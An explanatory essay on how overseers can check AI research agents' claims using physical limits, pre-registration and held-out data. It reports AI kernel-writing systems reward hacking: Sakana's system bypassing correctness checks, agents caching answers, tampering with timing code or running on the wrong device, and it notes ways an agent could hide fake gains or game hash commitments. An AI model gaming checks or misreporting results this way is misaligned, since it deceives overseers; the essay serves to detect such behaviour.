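# Checking AI research from the outside: simple predictions, known limits and held-out data

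## What can someone check without following the work?

An outsider check tests a research claim without requiring the checker to follow the reasoning that produced it. Researchers have long used such checks on one another's work, mostly as a quick filter before a proper reading. They matter more when the author is an AI research agent, an AI system that designs and runs experiments or derivations and writes up the results with little human help. The overseer, the person who decides whether an AI research programme continues, may have neither the time nor the training for a proper reading, and then has to rely heavily on outsider checks.

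Suppose an agent gives an overseer a sixty-page paper on a new way of training language models. Its main claim is that the method reaches the usual quality with a quarter of the usual computing power. Half of the paper is a derivation in notation the agent invented. The overseer has a week to decide whether to use the method in the next large training run. She has managed such projects for years, but she cannot follow the derivation, and the two colleagues who might be able to follow it would need a month.

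On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that there was a four-page note but no paper. The proof came only as code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and ran to 17 million lines, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Just looking at each line for two seconds, eight hours a day, would take a reader more than three years.

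The volume of AI research makes it harder to check. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released. They fell into 372 families of results, and each result took about three hours of computing on average, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI maths release* (2026). The work is also cheap. OpenAI had announced ten new results in August, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the computing cost of finding all ten at roughly $2,000.

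Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, explains why the existing filters cope badly with this. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, and that effort kept out many bad papers. AI has removed much of the effort of writing without reducing the effort of checking to a comparable degree, and everyone who wants to check a paper has to repeat the checking. Peer review is under the same strain. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the manuscript reviews for a major AI conference. Ma proposes publishing each argument as a graph of small claims and the evidence for them, which would make the reasoning easier to follow. Outsider checks test the results of the reasoning instead, without following it.

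### Goldman's novice and the eclipse

The overseer's problem is an old one in philosophy. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can justifiably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe without becoming an expert. He was partly answering John Hardwig, who held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind.

Goldman's answer depends on a distinction between esoteric and exoteric statements. A statement is esoteric for a novice if it belongs to the experts' field and the novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true. It is exoteric if the novice can. Some esoteric statements use vocabulary the novice does not understand, while others are clear but the novice still cannot assess them. In the overseer's paper, the steps of the derivation are of the first sort, since she does not understand them. The claim about "a quarter of the usual computing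 power" is of the second, since she knows what it means but cannot tell whether it is true.

What makes the distinction useful is that a statement can move from one side to the other. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. For ordinary people in the year 2000 this was esoteric: they could only guess. On the day itself, anybody standing in a street in Santa Fe can settle it by looking up. The passer-by has learned no astronomy in the meantime, and the calculation behind the forecast is as opaque as ever. (Goldman evidently chose the date for illustration. The solar eclipses of 2130 fall in February, August and December, so an astronomer who really made this forecast would fail the test, and the passer-by would know it.)

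The precision of the forecast matters too. At least two solar eclipses happen somewhere on Earth every year, so a forecast of "an eclipse in the 2130s" would come true whatever the forecaster knew. In Goldman's medical example, a doctor chooses from tens of thousands of drugs and names the one that cures the patient, which is hard to explain by luck.

Goldman uses eclipse predictions to show how a novice can verify an expert's record. If someone repeatedly makes statements that nobody else can assess at the time, and the statements repeatedly turn out to be true, the novice can infer that this person has some special way of knowing. Using the same method to check a single claim gives weaker evidence than checking a whole record. A correct forecast is also stronger evidence for the predicted date than for the theory behind it. Babylonian astronomers, for example, forecast eclipses from cycles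 in their records without a correct account of why eclipses happen.

Another of Goldman's examples is a broken air-conditioning system. An untrained owner cannot say which repair will work, but can tell whether the system works afterwards. Similarly, running an experiment can turn a statement only experts can judge ("esoteric") into one an outsider can judge ("exoteric") in an afternoon. The overseer has to find a consequence of the paper's claim that she can judge for herself, now or soon.

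### Four families of check

The quickest check is to compare a result with a known limit. For example, a computer chip can perform only so many operations per second. If the training run in a paper would have needed more operations than its chips could perform in the stated hours, something in the paper is wrong, however convincing the derivation looks. This kind of limit is called a physical bound. Anyone can compute it from known laws or specifications, and no true result can exceed it.

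An eclipse forecast is a prediction fixed in advance, and an AI agent can make the same kind of prediction about its research. Before the next training run starts, the agent records the score it expects, the analysis that will measure it, and the date. This is called pre-registration, and it stops the agent from adjusting the prediction to fit the result.

To use held-out data, the overseer withholds some test problems from the agent and scores the finished method on them. A method that did well because it was fitted to the problems the agent worked with will tend to do worse on the new ones.

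The remaining checks test other things that should be true if the agent's explanation is right and that are easy to observe. Suppose the paper attributes the saving to the order in which the model reads its training text. Then shuffling the text should make the saving disappear. The shuffled run is a negative control, a test on a case where the claimed effect should be absent. If the saving remains after shuffling, the explanation has an error.

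An overseer can make these checks without reading the derivation, but she needs to check separately that the numbers she sees are the ones the work produced. The claim must also have a consequence she can judge, and some claims in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, may have none that is easy to test.

### Two ways for a check to go wrong

Suppose a buyer who knows nothing about engines checks a seller's claim that a used car is sound by driving it for ten minutes. If 60 of every 100 cars with a serious fault would run normally for that long, the probability that a false claim passes the check, called the false-pass rate, is 60%. If 5 of every 100 sound cars would fail to start because of a flat battery, the probability that a true claim fails the check, called the false-alarm rate, is 5%.

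A check's false-alarm rate is the share of true claims it rejects, and its false-pass rate is the share of false claims it accepts, so a check can be good on one and poor on the other. A correctly computed physical bound almost never rejects a true claim, but it passes every false claim that is physically possible. For example, if a new training method saves nothing, a claimed saving of three quarters may still break no law of physics. Checking an eclipse forecast for a given day and town has a much lower false-pass rate, though thick cloud could hide the eclipse and cause a false alarm.

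The probability that a car which passed is sound depends on both rates and on how many of the cars on the forecourt are bad. The likelihood ratio, which combines the two rates, is used to calculate it.

The false-pass rate can also rise once the seller knows what the check will be. A seller who expects every buyer to drive round the block can charge the battery and warm the engine without repairing a faulty gearbox. The equivalent in AI is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a test without doing what the test was meant to measure. A check that an overseer reuses many times is therefore likely to catch less than it did at first.

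### Credentials and track records

Most people in the overseer's position would first ask who wrote the paper. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts, since a degree means that established members of a field judged the candidate competent. But agreement is weaker evidence than it seems when the experts are not independent. His extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. They would agree whether the claim was true or false, so their agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are. An overseer should worry about this when asking a second copy of the AI model that wrote the paper to review it. The copy may catch some mistakes, but it will probably miss many of the same ones the first copy missed.

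Goldman thinks that past track records may be the novice's best evidence, though he concedes that novices can only occasionally get hold of them. With AI agents this is easier in one respect, because an overseer can set an agent hundreds of problems with known answers. But a track record shows how reliable an author is on average, and the overseer has to judge a single paper. Four days after the October release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted three withdrawn proofs and another 14 that had needed repairs, which they describe as normal for mathematics at the frontier. The same model had produced every paper in the release, so its track record couldn't help a reader pick out the bad ones.

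### Machine-checked proof

Machine-checked proof has a better claim to replace outsider checks, because it examines the paper itself without requiring anyone to follow the argument. Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that a formal proof has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, software does the checking, and Lean is the most popular such program among mathematicians. No outsider check is nearly as good at establishing whether a proof is valid.

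Checking that a proof is valid doesn't show that it proves the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right to a casual reader. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Lean still compiles it because it is well-formed.

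That slip would come to light, because no proof of a false statement will compile. A true statement that is weaker than the advertised one is more troublesome, because its proof can be valid. Xena reports that of 290 theorems in the OpenAI release that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

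Understanding a theorem's statement can require a specialist. In a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, the definitions that determine what the statement means take up about 5,600 lines. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions.

The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case because its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement, and ran several separate proof checkers on the proof itself. This required someone to understand the statement, but not the proof's 17 million lines. A day after the release, the communities declared full confidence in the result.

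The overseer with the sixty-page paper could also ask for a Lean proof of the derivation, which would be worth having. It would show that the saving follows from the paper's assumptions about how networks learn. But no proof checker can determine whether real networks meet those assumptions, because that depends on what happens when they are trained.

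## Is the claimed number possible?

Besides its derivation, the sixty-page paper the overseer is checking reports the size of the model, the amount of training text, the number of chips and the days they ran. She can check these numbers against a physical limit with a calculator. A rough estimate of the limit is enough, as long as she makes every guess in the claim's favour. If the claim still exceeds the limit, her guesses can't be the reason.

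Suppose the paper describes a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) trained on 2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the run needed about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The paper lists 2,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia. Each can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Even if every chip ran at that speed without pause, the run would have taken seven days. Real runs often get less than half of the peak speed, so it would probably have taken about twice as long or more.

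If the paper reports three days, something in it is wrong. The agent might reply that it used 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast. That would bring the minimum down to three and a half days, and the claim would still fail. For larger errors she needs even less care, since an estimate that is off by a factor of ten can still expose a claim that is off by a factor of a hundred. (Pure arithmetic can also rule out some reported data, such as an average that no set of whole-number scores could produce.)

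### Two limits on one multiplication

This check is most developed for GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics chip. AI companies want faster kernels because they make models cheaper to train and run, and AI agents now write many of them. KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford, gives an AI system 250 such operations in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and measures how much faster the system's kernels run than PyTorch's own.

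The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* calculates the minimum time for multiplying two 4096×4096 matrices on an H100. The resulting matrix has 4096² entries, about 16.8 million. Each entry takes 4096 multiplications and about as many additions, so the total is 2 × 4096³ operations, or about 137 billion. At 990 trillion operations a second, the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds.

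The chip also has to read both matrices from its memory and write the answer back. Each of the three matrices has 16.8 million entries, and each entry takes two bytes, so the total is about 100 million bytes. The memory can move 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so the transfers take at least 0.03 milliseconds.

A chip can calculate and move data at the same time, so the minimum running time is the larger of the two times rather than their sum. Here that is the 0.138 milliseconds of arithmetic. If a kernel seems to finish sooner, something is wrong. When adding two matrices, the 0.03 milliseconds of memory traffic sets the minimum, because there is only one operation per entry and the arithmetic takes almost no time. Engineers call this method the roofline model.

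The estimate assumes that the arithmetic units never sit idle, that starting the program takes no time, and that each number moves to or from memory only once. Good kernels are slower in practice, so the Stanford lab recommends a closer look even at a kernel that only just reaches the limit.

People usually report a speedup, which is a ratio, so its limit also depends on how long the original program takes. If PyTorch takes 0.2 milliseconds for this multiplication, no replacement that does the same arithmetic can be more than 1.45 times as fast. If the original program was so inefficient that it took 20 milliseconds, a hundredfold speedup would be possible.

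### Sakana's hundredfold speedups

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that uses language models to write kernels, keeps the fastest ones and shows them to the models as examples for the next attempt. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks. The announcement drew attention for its largest claimed speedups. Sakana advertised 10 to 100 times on common operations, and the project page lists 381 times for one operation and 147 times for multiplying lower triangular matrices, which contain only zeros above the diagonal.

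Some speedups of this size are possible. One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on the diagonal, and Sakana's kernel ran about 57 times faster than PyTorch on it. A program that treats the diagonal matrix like any other does thousands of times more arithmetic than necessary, so avoiding that extra arithmetic could plausibly explain the speedup.

The 147-fold speedup is much harder to explain this way. Multiplying two lower triangular matrices takes about a sixth of the arithmetic of a full multiplication, so skipping the zeros could give a speedup of about six times. Moving from 32-bit arithmetic to the H100's fast 16-bit units, with some loss of accuracy, could give another factor of about 15. Together they give a factor of about 90, before any loss to memory traffic. To reach 147, PyTorch's multiplication would have to leave much of the chip idle.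 Yet Lange and colleagues remark in the same paper that matrix multiplications were hard to improve because the existing ones are already highly optimised. This calculation was reason enough to find out where the speed came from before publishing the number, though it doesn't prove that the kernel was broken.

Sakana had released more than 17,000 of its kernels, so anyone with the right chip could test them. Third-party tests soon failed to confirm the speedups, as Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. According to Clark (2025) in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 401*, a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and traced the fault to the code that graded them. In some cases the system had found a way to avoid the correctness check, so a kernel could get a high score without doing the calculation.

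By February 24, four days after the date on the paper, Sakana had confirmed the fault. It said the system had also exploited weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks, apologised for the oversight and promised a revised paper. According to Halfacree, the company had thrown out some early results before the announcement because the system was reusing answers left over from a PyTorch run. Sakana closed that loophole, but others evidently remained. Its chief executive, David Ha, later put the real gain "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarises a Nikkei Asia report. That would be a speedup of 1.1 to 2 times.

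In a September follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they left out the tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some kernels that passed KernelBench's checks showed fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

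Some fake speedups came from correct answers to flawed tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had already found 43 KernelBench tasks with serious flaws. One flaw involved softmax, an operation that turns a list of numbers into fractions that add up to 1. If the task is to average those fractions, the answer for a list of a thousand numbers is always one thousandth. A program can return that constant without looking at its input. It will be correct and will beat any limit computed from the operations in the task description, because the task can be solved without them.

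### Kernel benchmarks since Sakana

Newer benchmarks compute such limits routinely. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) describe Nvidia's *SOL-ExecBench*, which has 235 kernel tasks taken from 124 AI models. For each task, software calculates the arithmetic time and the memory time and uses the larger as the limit. If a kernel runs faster than the limit, the researchers check the kernel for cheating and the limit for mistakes.

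While running their own agents on the benchmark, Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of the submissions for reward hacking. Some programs did work that the timer didn't measure. Others computed the answer once, stored it, and returned the stored copy during the timed run. A few tampered with the timing code or calculated less precisely than the task required. Most of the defences against this don't rely on physical limits. The test software changes the inputs between runs, clears stored data, checks that the timing functions haven't been altered, and uses a language model to read the code. The 14.5% therefore measures how often the whole system caught agents cheating, and the speed limit is only one part of that system.

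Lin and colleagues also compared each kernel's speedup over PyTorch with its distance from the hardware limit and found almost no correlation (0.10). A kernel can be ten times faster than PyTorch and still ten times slower than the chip allows. An overseer who is told only the speedup should also ask for the measured time and the minimum time the hardware allows, because the speedup may mostly reflect how slow the old program was.

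*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026), from ETH Zurich, covers 722 kernels, many of them from scientific computing. It automatically flags speedups that the hardware cannot deliver, along with code that does suspicious things such as reading the timer. These checks sent 54 of 10,633 graded submissions to manual inspection, about one in 200, which is few enough for a person to review properly.

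Budanaz and colleagues loosened some of their safeguards to find out whether they were necessary. When the test inputs stayed the same from run to run, one model's program scored a 5,309-fold speedup by storing its answer and reusing it when the input repeated. On new inputs the speedup was 20-fold. This is why HPCAgent-Bench, like the benchmark KernelBench-Verified, hides its test inputs. An impossible number is also not enough reason to dismiss all the work behind it, since a 20-fold speedup is an excellent result.

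The limit also has to be for the right machine. In tests meant for an ordinary processor, two programs ran their calculations on the graphics chip instead. The graphics chip may easily reach times that are impossible for the processor, so a large enough speedup from this kind of cheating would break the processor's limit. A smaller speedup would not. Budanaz and colleagues separately check which device each program uses, and that check caught both programs.

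### Neutrons from one watt of fusion

Conservation laws set much firmer limits than chip specifications, which change every year or two, or the arithmetic, which a clever programmer may find a way around. If a process releases energy, the energy must come from somewhere, and the process that supplies it usually leaves other traces in fixed proportions.

On March 23, 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a flask at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron. The deuterium soaked into a palladium electrode, and the cell seemed to give off more heat than they had put in. Krivit (2006), in a talk on the history of the claim, put it at four watts. Measuring small amounts of excess heat in such a cell takes a specialist,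 but ordinary deuterium fusion also releases neutrons, and their number can be calculated from the heat.

Two deuterium nuclei usually fuse in one of two ways, which are about equally common. One produces helium-3 and a neutron and releases 3.27 million electronvolts. The other produces tritium and a proton and releases 4.03 million. The average is 3.65 million electronvolts, or 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules. One watt is one joule per second, so producing it takes 1 ÷ (5.8 × 10⁻¹³), or about 1.7 × 10¹², fusions per second. Half of them release a neutron, which makes roughly 10¹² neutrons per second for each watt. This estimate favors the claim because it counts all the energy as heat in the cell. Many neutrons would escape and take energy with them, so a watt of measured heat would need more fusions.

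Fleischmann, Pons and their student Marvin Hawkins estimated in their paper that neutrons and tritium were produced about a billion times too slowly to account for the heat. A billionth of 10¹² neutrons per second is a thousand. Pons later admitted errors in those neutron results but stood by the heat claim. Krivit notes that the neutrons from a single watt of fusion would kill an unshielded person, so even critics who knew no electrochemistry could reasonably ask why the two chemists were still alive.

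Physicists at the California Institute of Technology were in a similar position to the overseer. One of them recalled in *Engineering & Science* (1989), the institute's magazine, that nobody in his group knew much about electrochemistry. But they knew how to detect neutrons and gamma rays, and thought they could do it better than almost anybody, so they looked for those.

Supporters of cold fusion replied that the reaction inside palladium was a new process, so the proportions known from ordinary fusion need not apply. This is a legitimate answer, because the neutron count rules out four watts of ordinary deuterium fusion but not an unknown reaction that makes heat without neutrons.

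The reply made the claim harder to defend, though. The original claim was that a known reaction was happening in a surprising place. The new claim also needed an unknown reaction, and the established physics of fusion could no longer support it. The most popular candidate was fusion into helium-4. Deuterium ordinarily does this only about once in ten million fusions, and releases a powerful gamma ray when it does. The palladium would have to make this rare outcome the normal one and also turn the gamma ray's energy into heat. Meanwhile, the main evidence for any nuclear reaction was the heat itself, and a mistake in measuring the heat would explain it without new physics.

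The revised claim was also harder to test. Fusion into helium-4 releases about 23.8 million electronvolts, so a cell producing one watt would make about 2.6 × 10¹¹ helium atoms per second. In a day, that adds up to just under a cubic millimetre of gas, about as much helium as there is in a sixth of a litre of ordinary air. A small air leak could therefore be mistaken for evidence of fusion, whereas no leak could produce a trillion neutrons per second. *Engineering & Science* (1994) described cold fusion as "effectively dead" after other scientists had examined it.

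An AI research agent whose number fails a check can reply, as the cold-fusion chemists did, that its method is new and the old limit does not apply. The overseer should treat this reply as a second claim that needs its own evidence, and ask what else would be true if the method were new.

### Correct programs that beat the limit

Sometimes the reply is right. In *Omokage*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 28 AI models to rewrite 30 numerical programs to run fast on a recent Nvidia chip, and calculated a roofline limit for each program. The best model was Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and the programs it rewrote correctly ran at twice that limit on average.

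Most of the results that beat the limit were valid. In 103 of them, the program kept the original algorithm and passed the correctness tests. Of these programs, 66 used shorter number formats. The limit was based on calculating in the task's own format, usually 32-bit, but the chip has special units that process shorter numbers 15 to 30 times faster. A program can split a long number into short pieces, process them on the fast units and recover most of the accuracy. The other 37 programs kept data on the chip for several steps of a calculation, while the limit was based on accessing memory at every step.

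Some models changed the algorithm. One of the programs repeats an averaging step 662 times along a line of numbers. Gemini 4 Neon worked out the combined effect of all 662 steps and applied it at once, and its program ran 201 times faster than the limit allowed.

These limits applied to only one way of doing the job, so they were not physical bounds by the strict definition. The same is partly true of the matrix multiplication on the H100. The figure of 137 billion operations assumes the method taught in school, and mathematicians have known since 1969 that other methods need fewer. The 0.03 milliseconds for memory is a safer limit because, unless the input is predictable, any method has to read the matrices and write the answer.

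Making a limit more realistic can also make it possible to beat, as Zhang and colleagues' revisions show. Two AI models drafted 30 limits, criticising each other's drafts until they agreed, and the researchers then changed 9 of them. For the averaging program, the AI draft counted each number's trip to memory once for the whole run. The researchers counted it at every step, which is more realistic and made the minimum time about 26 times longer. The fastest program that kept the original algorithm beat this new minimum by a factor of 12, but it still took about twice as long as the AI draft's minimum. The researchers' minimum is more useful for judging how good a kernel is, but the AI draft's was better for deciding whether a result is impossible. The 201-fold result would have beaten either one.

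The limits did expose some cheating. In an earlier round, one task was to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The test network had so many links of length zero that every shortest route had length zero. Programs from four models exploited this to beat the limit by 24 to 78 times. Another task was to solve a large set of equations. Five models replaced the general method with one that works well only on a special kind of equation, and reached up to 54 times the limit. The test equations were all of that kind, and the task description had said so, but Zhang and colleagues still recorded both cases as reward hacking. They replaced the inputs with measured Internet delays and more general equations, then ran all the agents again. Only one program then beat either limit, by using shorter numbers.

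The researchers could not judge whether a program was valid by how far it exceeded its limit. One valid program was 201 times faster than its limit, while an invalid one was only 24 times faster. The researchers instead had to find out how each program worked and whether it would still work on other inputs.

### Claims too small to be impossible

This check can easily miss a false claim of modest size. In the H100 multiplication example, PyTorch takes 0.2 milliseconds and the minimum possible time is 0.138 milliseconds. Suppose an agent writes a kernel that takes 0.19 milliseconds, but a timing error makes it appear to take 0.15. The reported speedup is then 1.33 instead of 1.05, and the check misses the error because 0.15 is still above the minimum.

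A check against hardware limits could have singled out Sakana's most extreme kernels, but the median speedup of 1.52 was physically possible, so the check could not have shown whether it was correct. A fake speedup of 1.5 on a single kernel would have been just as hard to spot. Many of the gains that AI research agents report are about this small, such as a training method that uses 10% less computing power or a model that scores three points higher on a test. An agent that knows the limit can also keep a fake result within it by making the program wait a little before it finishes.

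## What does a prediction fixed in advance add?

A claimed saving of 10% is within physical limits but may be due to luck. Two training runs with the same settings end with slightly different scores because the model's starting numbers and the order of the training text are random. If such runs typically land about a point above or below their average, the best of twenty will usually beat the average by nearly two points. An agent that reports only its best run can therefore show a gain for a method that does nothing, without making up any numbers.

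Pre-registration makes it much harder for an agent to cherry-pick a lucky run, since it has to predict the result before it knows which run will be lucky. The overseer then only has to compare the predicted number with the measured one.

### What goes into the record

A usable record contains the prediction, the analysis that will test it, and the result that would count as failure. Here is a rough example for the sixty-page paper. The agent will train a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, five times with the usual method and five times with the new one. The new method gets 30% of the usual computing power, slightly more than the quarter it supposedly needs. The agent will score each model once, at the end of training, on a named set of test problems. The claim fails if the new method's average score is lower.

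This test is small enough for the overseer to run. At six operations per parameter per token, an ordinary run of this size takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 84 hours on one H100 working at 40% of its peak speed. Together, the ten runs would take less than nine hours on 64 chips. They would test the method only on a small model, so a pass would leave some doubt about whether it works on the large one.

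If the record leaves a choice open, the agent can make it after seeing the results. For instance, if the record doesn't say when to score the model, the agent can score it at several points in training and report the best result. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, offers a template that fixes many of these choices in advance. It was designed for experiments in which AI models stand in for human participants, but most of it applies equally well when an AI agent is the experimenter. Researchers record the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the random settings, the statistical test, and how they will handle garbled answers or refusals. They may change the design during the experiment if they recorded the rule for doing so beforehand. One of Vaccaro's examples is to give the model 500 more tokens of context if its accuracy in a pilot is below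 20%.

The overseer also needs proof of when the agent wrote the record. A file's date is poor proof because software can reset it. The simplest solution is for the agent to send her the record and for her to keep it where the agent cannot edit it. Human researchers often use a public registry for this, such as the Open Science Framework's.

If the prediction has to stay secret for a while, the agent can publish a cryptographic hash of it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, which for the common SHA-256 function is 64 characters long. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text that produces the same one. When the agent later reveals the prediction, anyone can recompute the hash and compare. (Seventeenth-century astronomers used anagrams for this, with less success. In 1610 Galileo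 sent out a scrambled sentence about Saturn, and Kepler unscrambled it into a sentence about the moons of Mars.)

A hash doesn't show when it was made, so the agent has to submit it to a registry or some other outside party that records when it arrived. The agent could also easily cheat by submitting hashes of ten different predictions and revealing only the one that came true, so the overseer should count the hashes and insist on seeing the text behind every one.

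### Does it matter which came first?

Suppose the agent instead finished its experiments and then wrote a theory that fits all the results. Philosophers call this accommodation. Since the nineteenth century, they have disagreed about whether accommodating results supports a theory less than predicting them. William Whewell gave successful predictions special weight, while John Stuart Mill thought they mainly impressed the uninformed.

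John Maynard Keynes sided with Mill in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), where he called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". On this view, the support that evidence gives a theory depends only on the logical relation between the two, not on when somebody thought of the theory. If two chemists write down the same equation, one before the experiment and one after, it would be odd to believe the first chemist's equation and doubt the second's.

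The history of general relativity gives this view some support. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. The excess is about 43 seconds of arc per century, and Einstein derived that figure in 1915 from a theory with nothing he could adjust to get the right answer. Physicists count this result among the best early evidence for the theory, although the excess was already known.

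Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that the value of prediction depends on what the reader knows. Real measurements contain random errors. Given ten measurements, a curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through every point, but it will overfit, meaning that it follows the errors as well as the trend, and will probably miss the eleventh point badly. Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists, Annie Accommodator, who builds her theory using all the data, and Penny Predictor, who uses part of the data and then correctly predicts the rest. Annie may have made her theory complicated enough to fit the errors. If Penny had done that, her predictions would probably have failed, so their success is evidence that she didn't.

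A reader who can see how Annie worked may not need this evidence. If she weighed simplicity against fit by a sound method, Penny's success adds little, and Annie's theory may even be better because she used more data. In the case of Mercury, physicists could see that the theory had no adjustable numbers.

Keynes's view therefore works well for someone who can inspect a theory and knows how its author arrived at it. The overseer is not in that position. She can't tell how many adjustable parts the agent's derivation contains or how many earlier versions the agent threw away. A prediction tells her something that a specialist might learn by reading the paper. (Mill was arguably right that predictions impress the uninformed, but they have good reason to be impressed.)

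### Registration in medicine and psychology

Human researchers have tried pre-registration on a large scale, mainly because so many published results had failed to replicate. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project that repeated a large set of psychology studies and found statistically significant results in only 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the original studies.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same American institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 did. Around 2000, researchers began to register such trials publicly and to name the main outcome in advance. About half of the later trials found a benefit on some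 other heart-related outcome. Without registration, researchers could have presented that outcome as the main one.

Kaplan and Irvin compared two periods rather than running an experiment, so other changes could explain part of the drop. For example, ordinary treatment for heart disease improved over the same decades, which made it harder for a new drug to show a benefit. They did rule out two other explanations, since the share of trials that used a placebo had not changed and industry sponsorship was unrelated to the results. The fall from 57% to 8% is large enough that registration probably accounts for a good part of it.

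Psychology shows a similar gap. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens, 2021) compared 152 ordinary papers with 71 registered reports. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the result. Of the ordinary papers, 96% reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports. Some of the difference comes from the choice of topic, since many registered reports repeated earlier studies that people may already have doubted. The format also removes the temptation to leave a failed study unpublished. An overseer who wants the same benefit has to ask for the result of every registered test, including failures.

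A paper can also claim a pre-registration that doesn't cover its main finding. In November 2023, John Protzko and colleagues reported in *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* that four laboratories had made 16 new discoveries and then repeated one another's studies with a success rate of 86%. They credited careful methods, including pre-registration. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer examined the project's records and objected that Protzko's team had not pre-registered the analysis behind the headline claim, although the paper said they had. The laboratories had registered plans for their individual studies, but the project as a whole had set out to investigate whether effects shrink as researchers repeat them.

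The journal *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. Its editors also concluded that the authors had chosen outcome measures and analyses after seeing the data. The authors agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statement about pre-registration but disputed the other criticisms. Some of the authors were well-known advocates of pre-registration, so the statement may well have been an honest mistake, which the peer reviewers evidently missed too.

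Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *RegCheck*, cite a survey in which only about a third of reviewers for medical journals had consulted a trial registry in the previous two years. They also cite several studies which found that researchers often depart from their registered plans and often don't mention it. Comparing a registration with the paper is slow, so Cummins and colleagues built RegCheck, a free program, to speed it up. The user chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the main outcome. The program finds the most relevant passages in both documents, and a language model then judges whether they agree.

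RegCheck handles each point separately, because a chatbot that has just found one mismatch may be more inclined to find another. It also displays the original passages next to each judgement. The overseer may not understand either document as a whole, but she can usually spot a mismatch such as five planned runs and three reported ones. RegCheck can't help when a registration is too vague to contradict, which Cummins and colleagues describe as a common problem. They are still evaluating how accurate its judgements are.

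### AI analysts and their instructions

AI agents have as much freedom in their analyses as human researchers do. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents run 4,946 analyses of three datasets. One question was whether AI assistance makes programmers slower. Each agent received the data, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and decided everything else. Some agents were also told that the hypothesis was implausible, others that it was plausible, and others to look for analyses that supported it.

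The share of agents that found support for the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between those told it was implausible and those most strongly urged to find support. A second AI system audited every run, including the code and intermediate results. It rejected a third of all runs and more than half of those by agents told to look for support. These rejections narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

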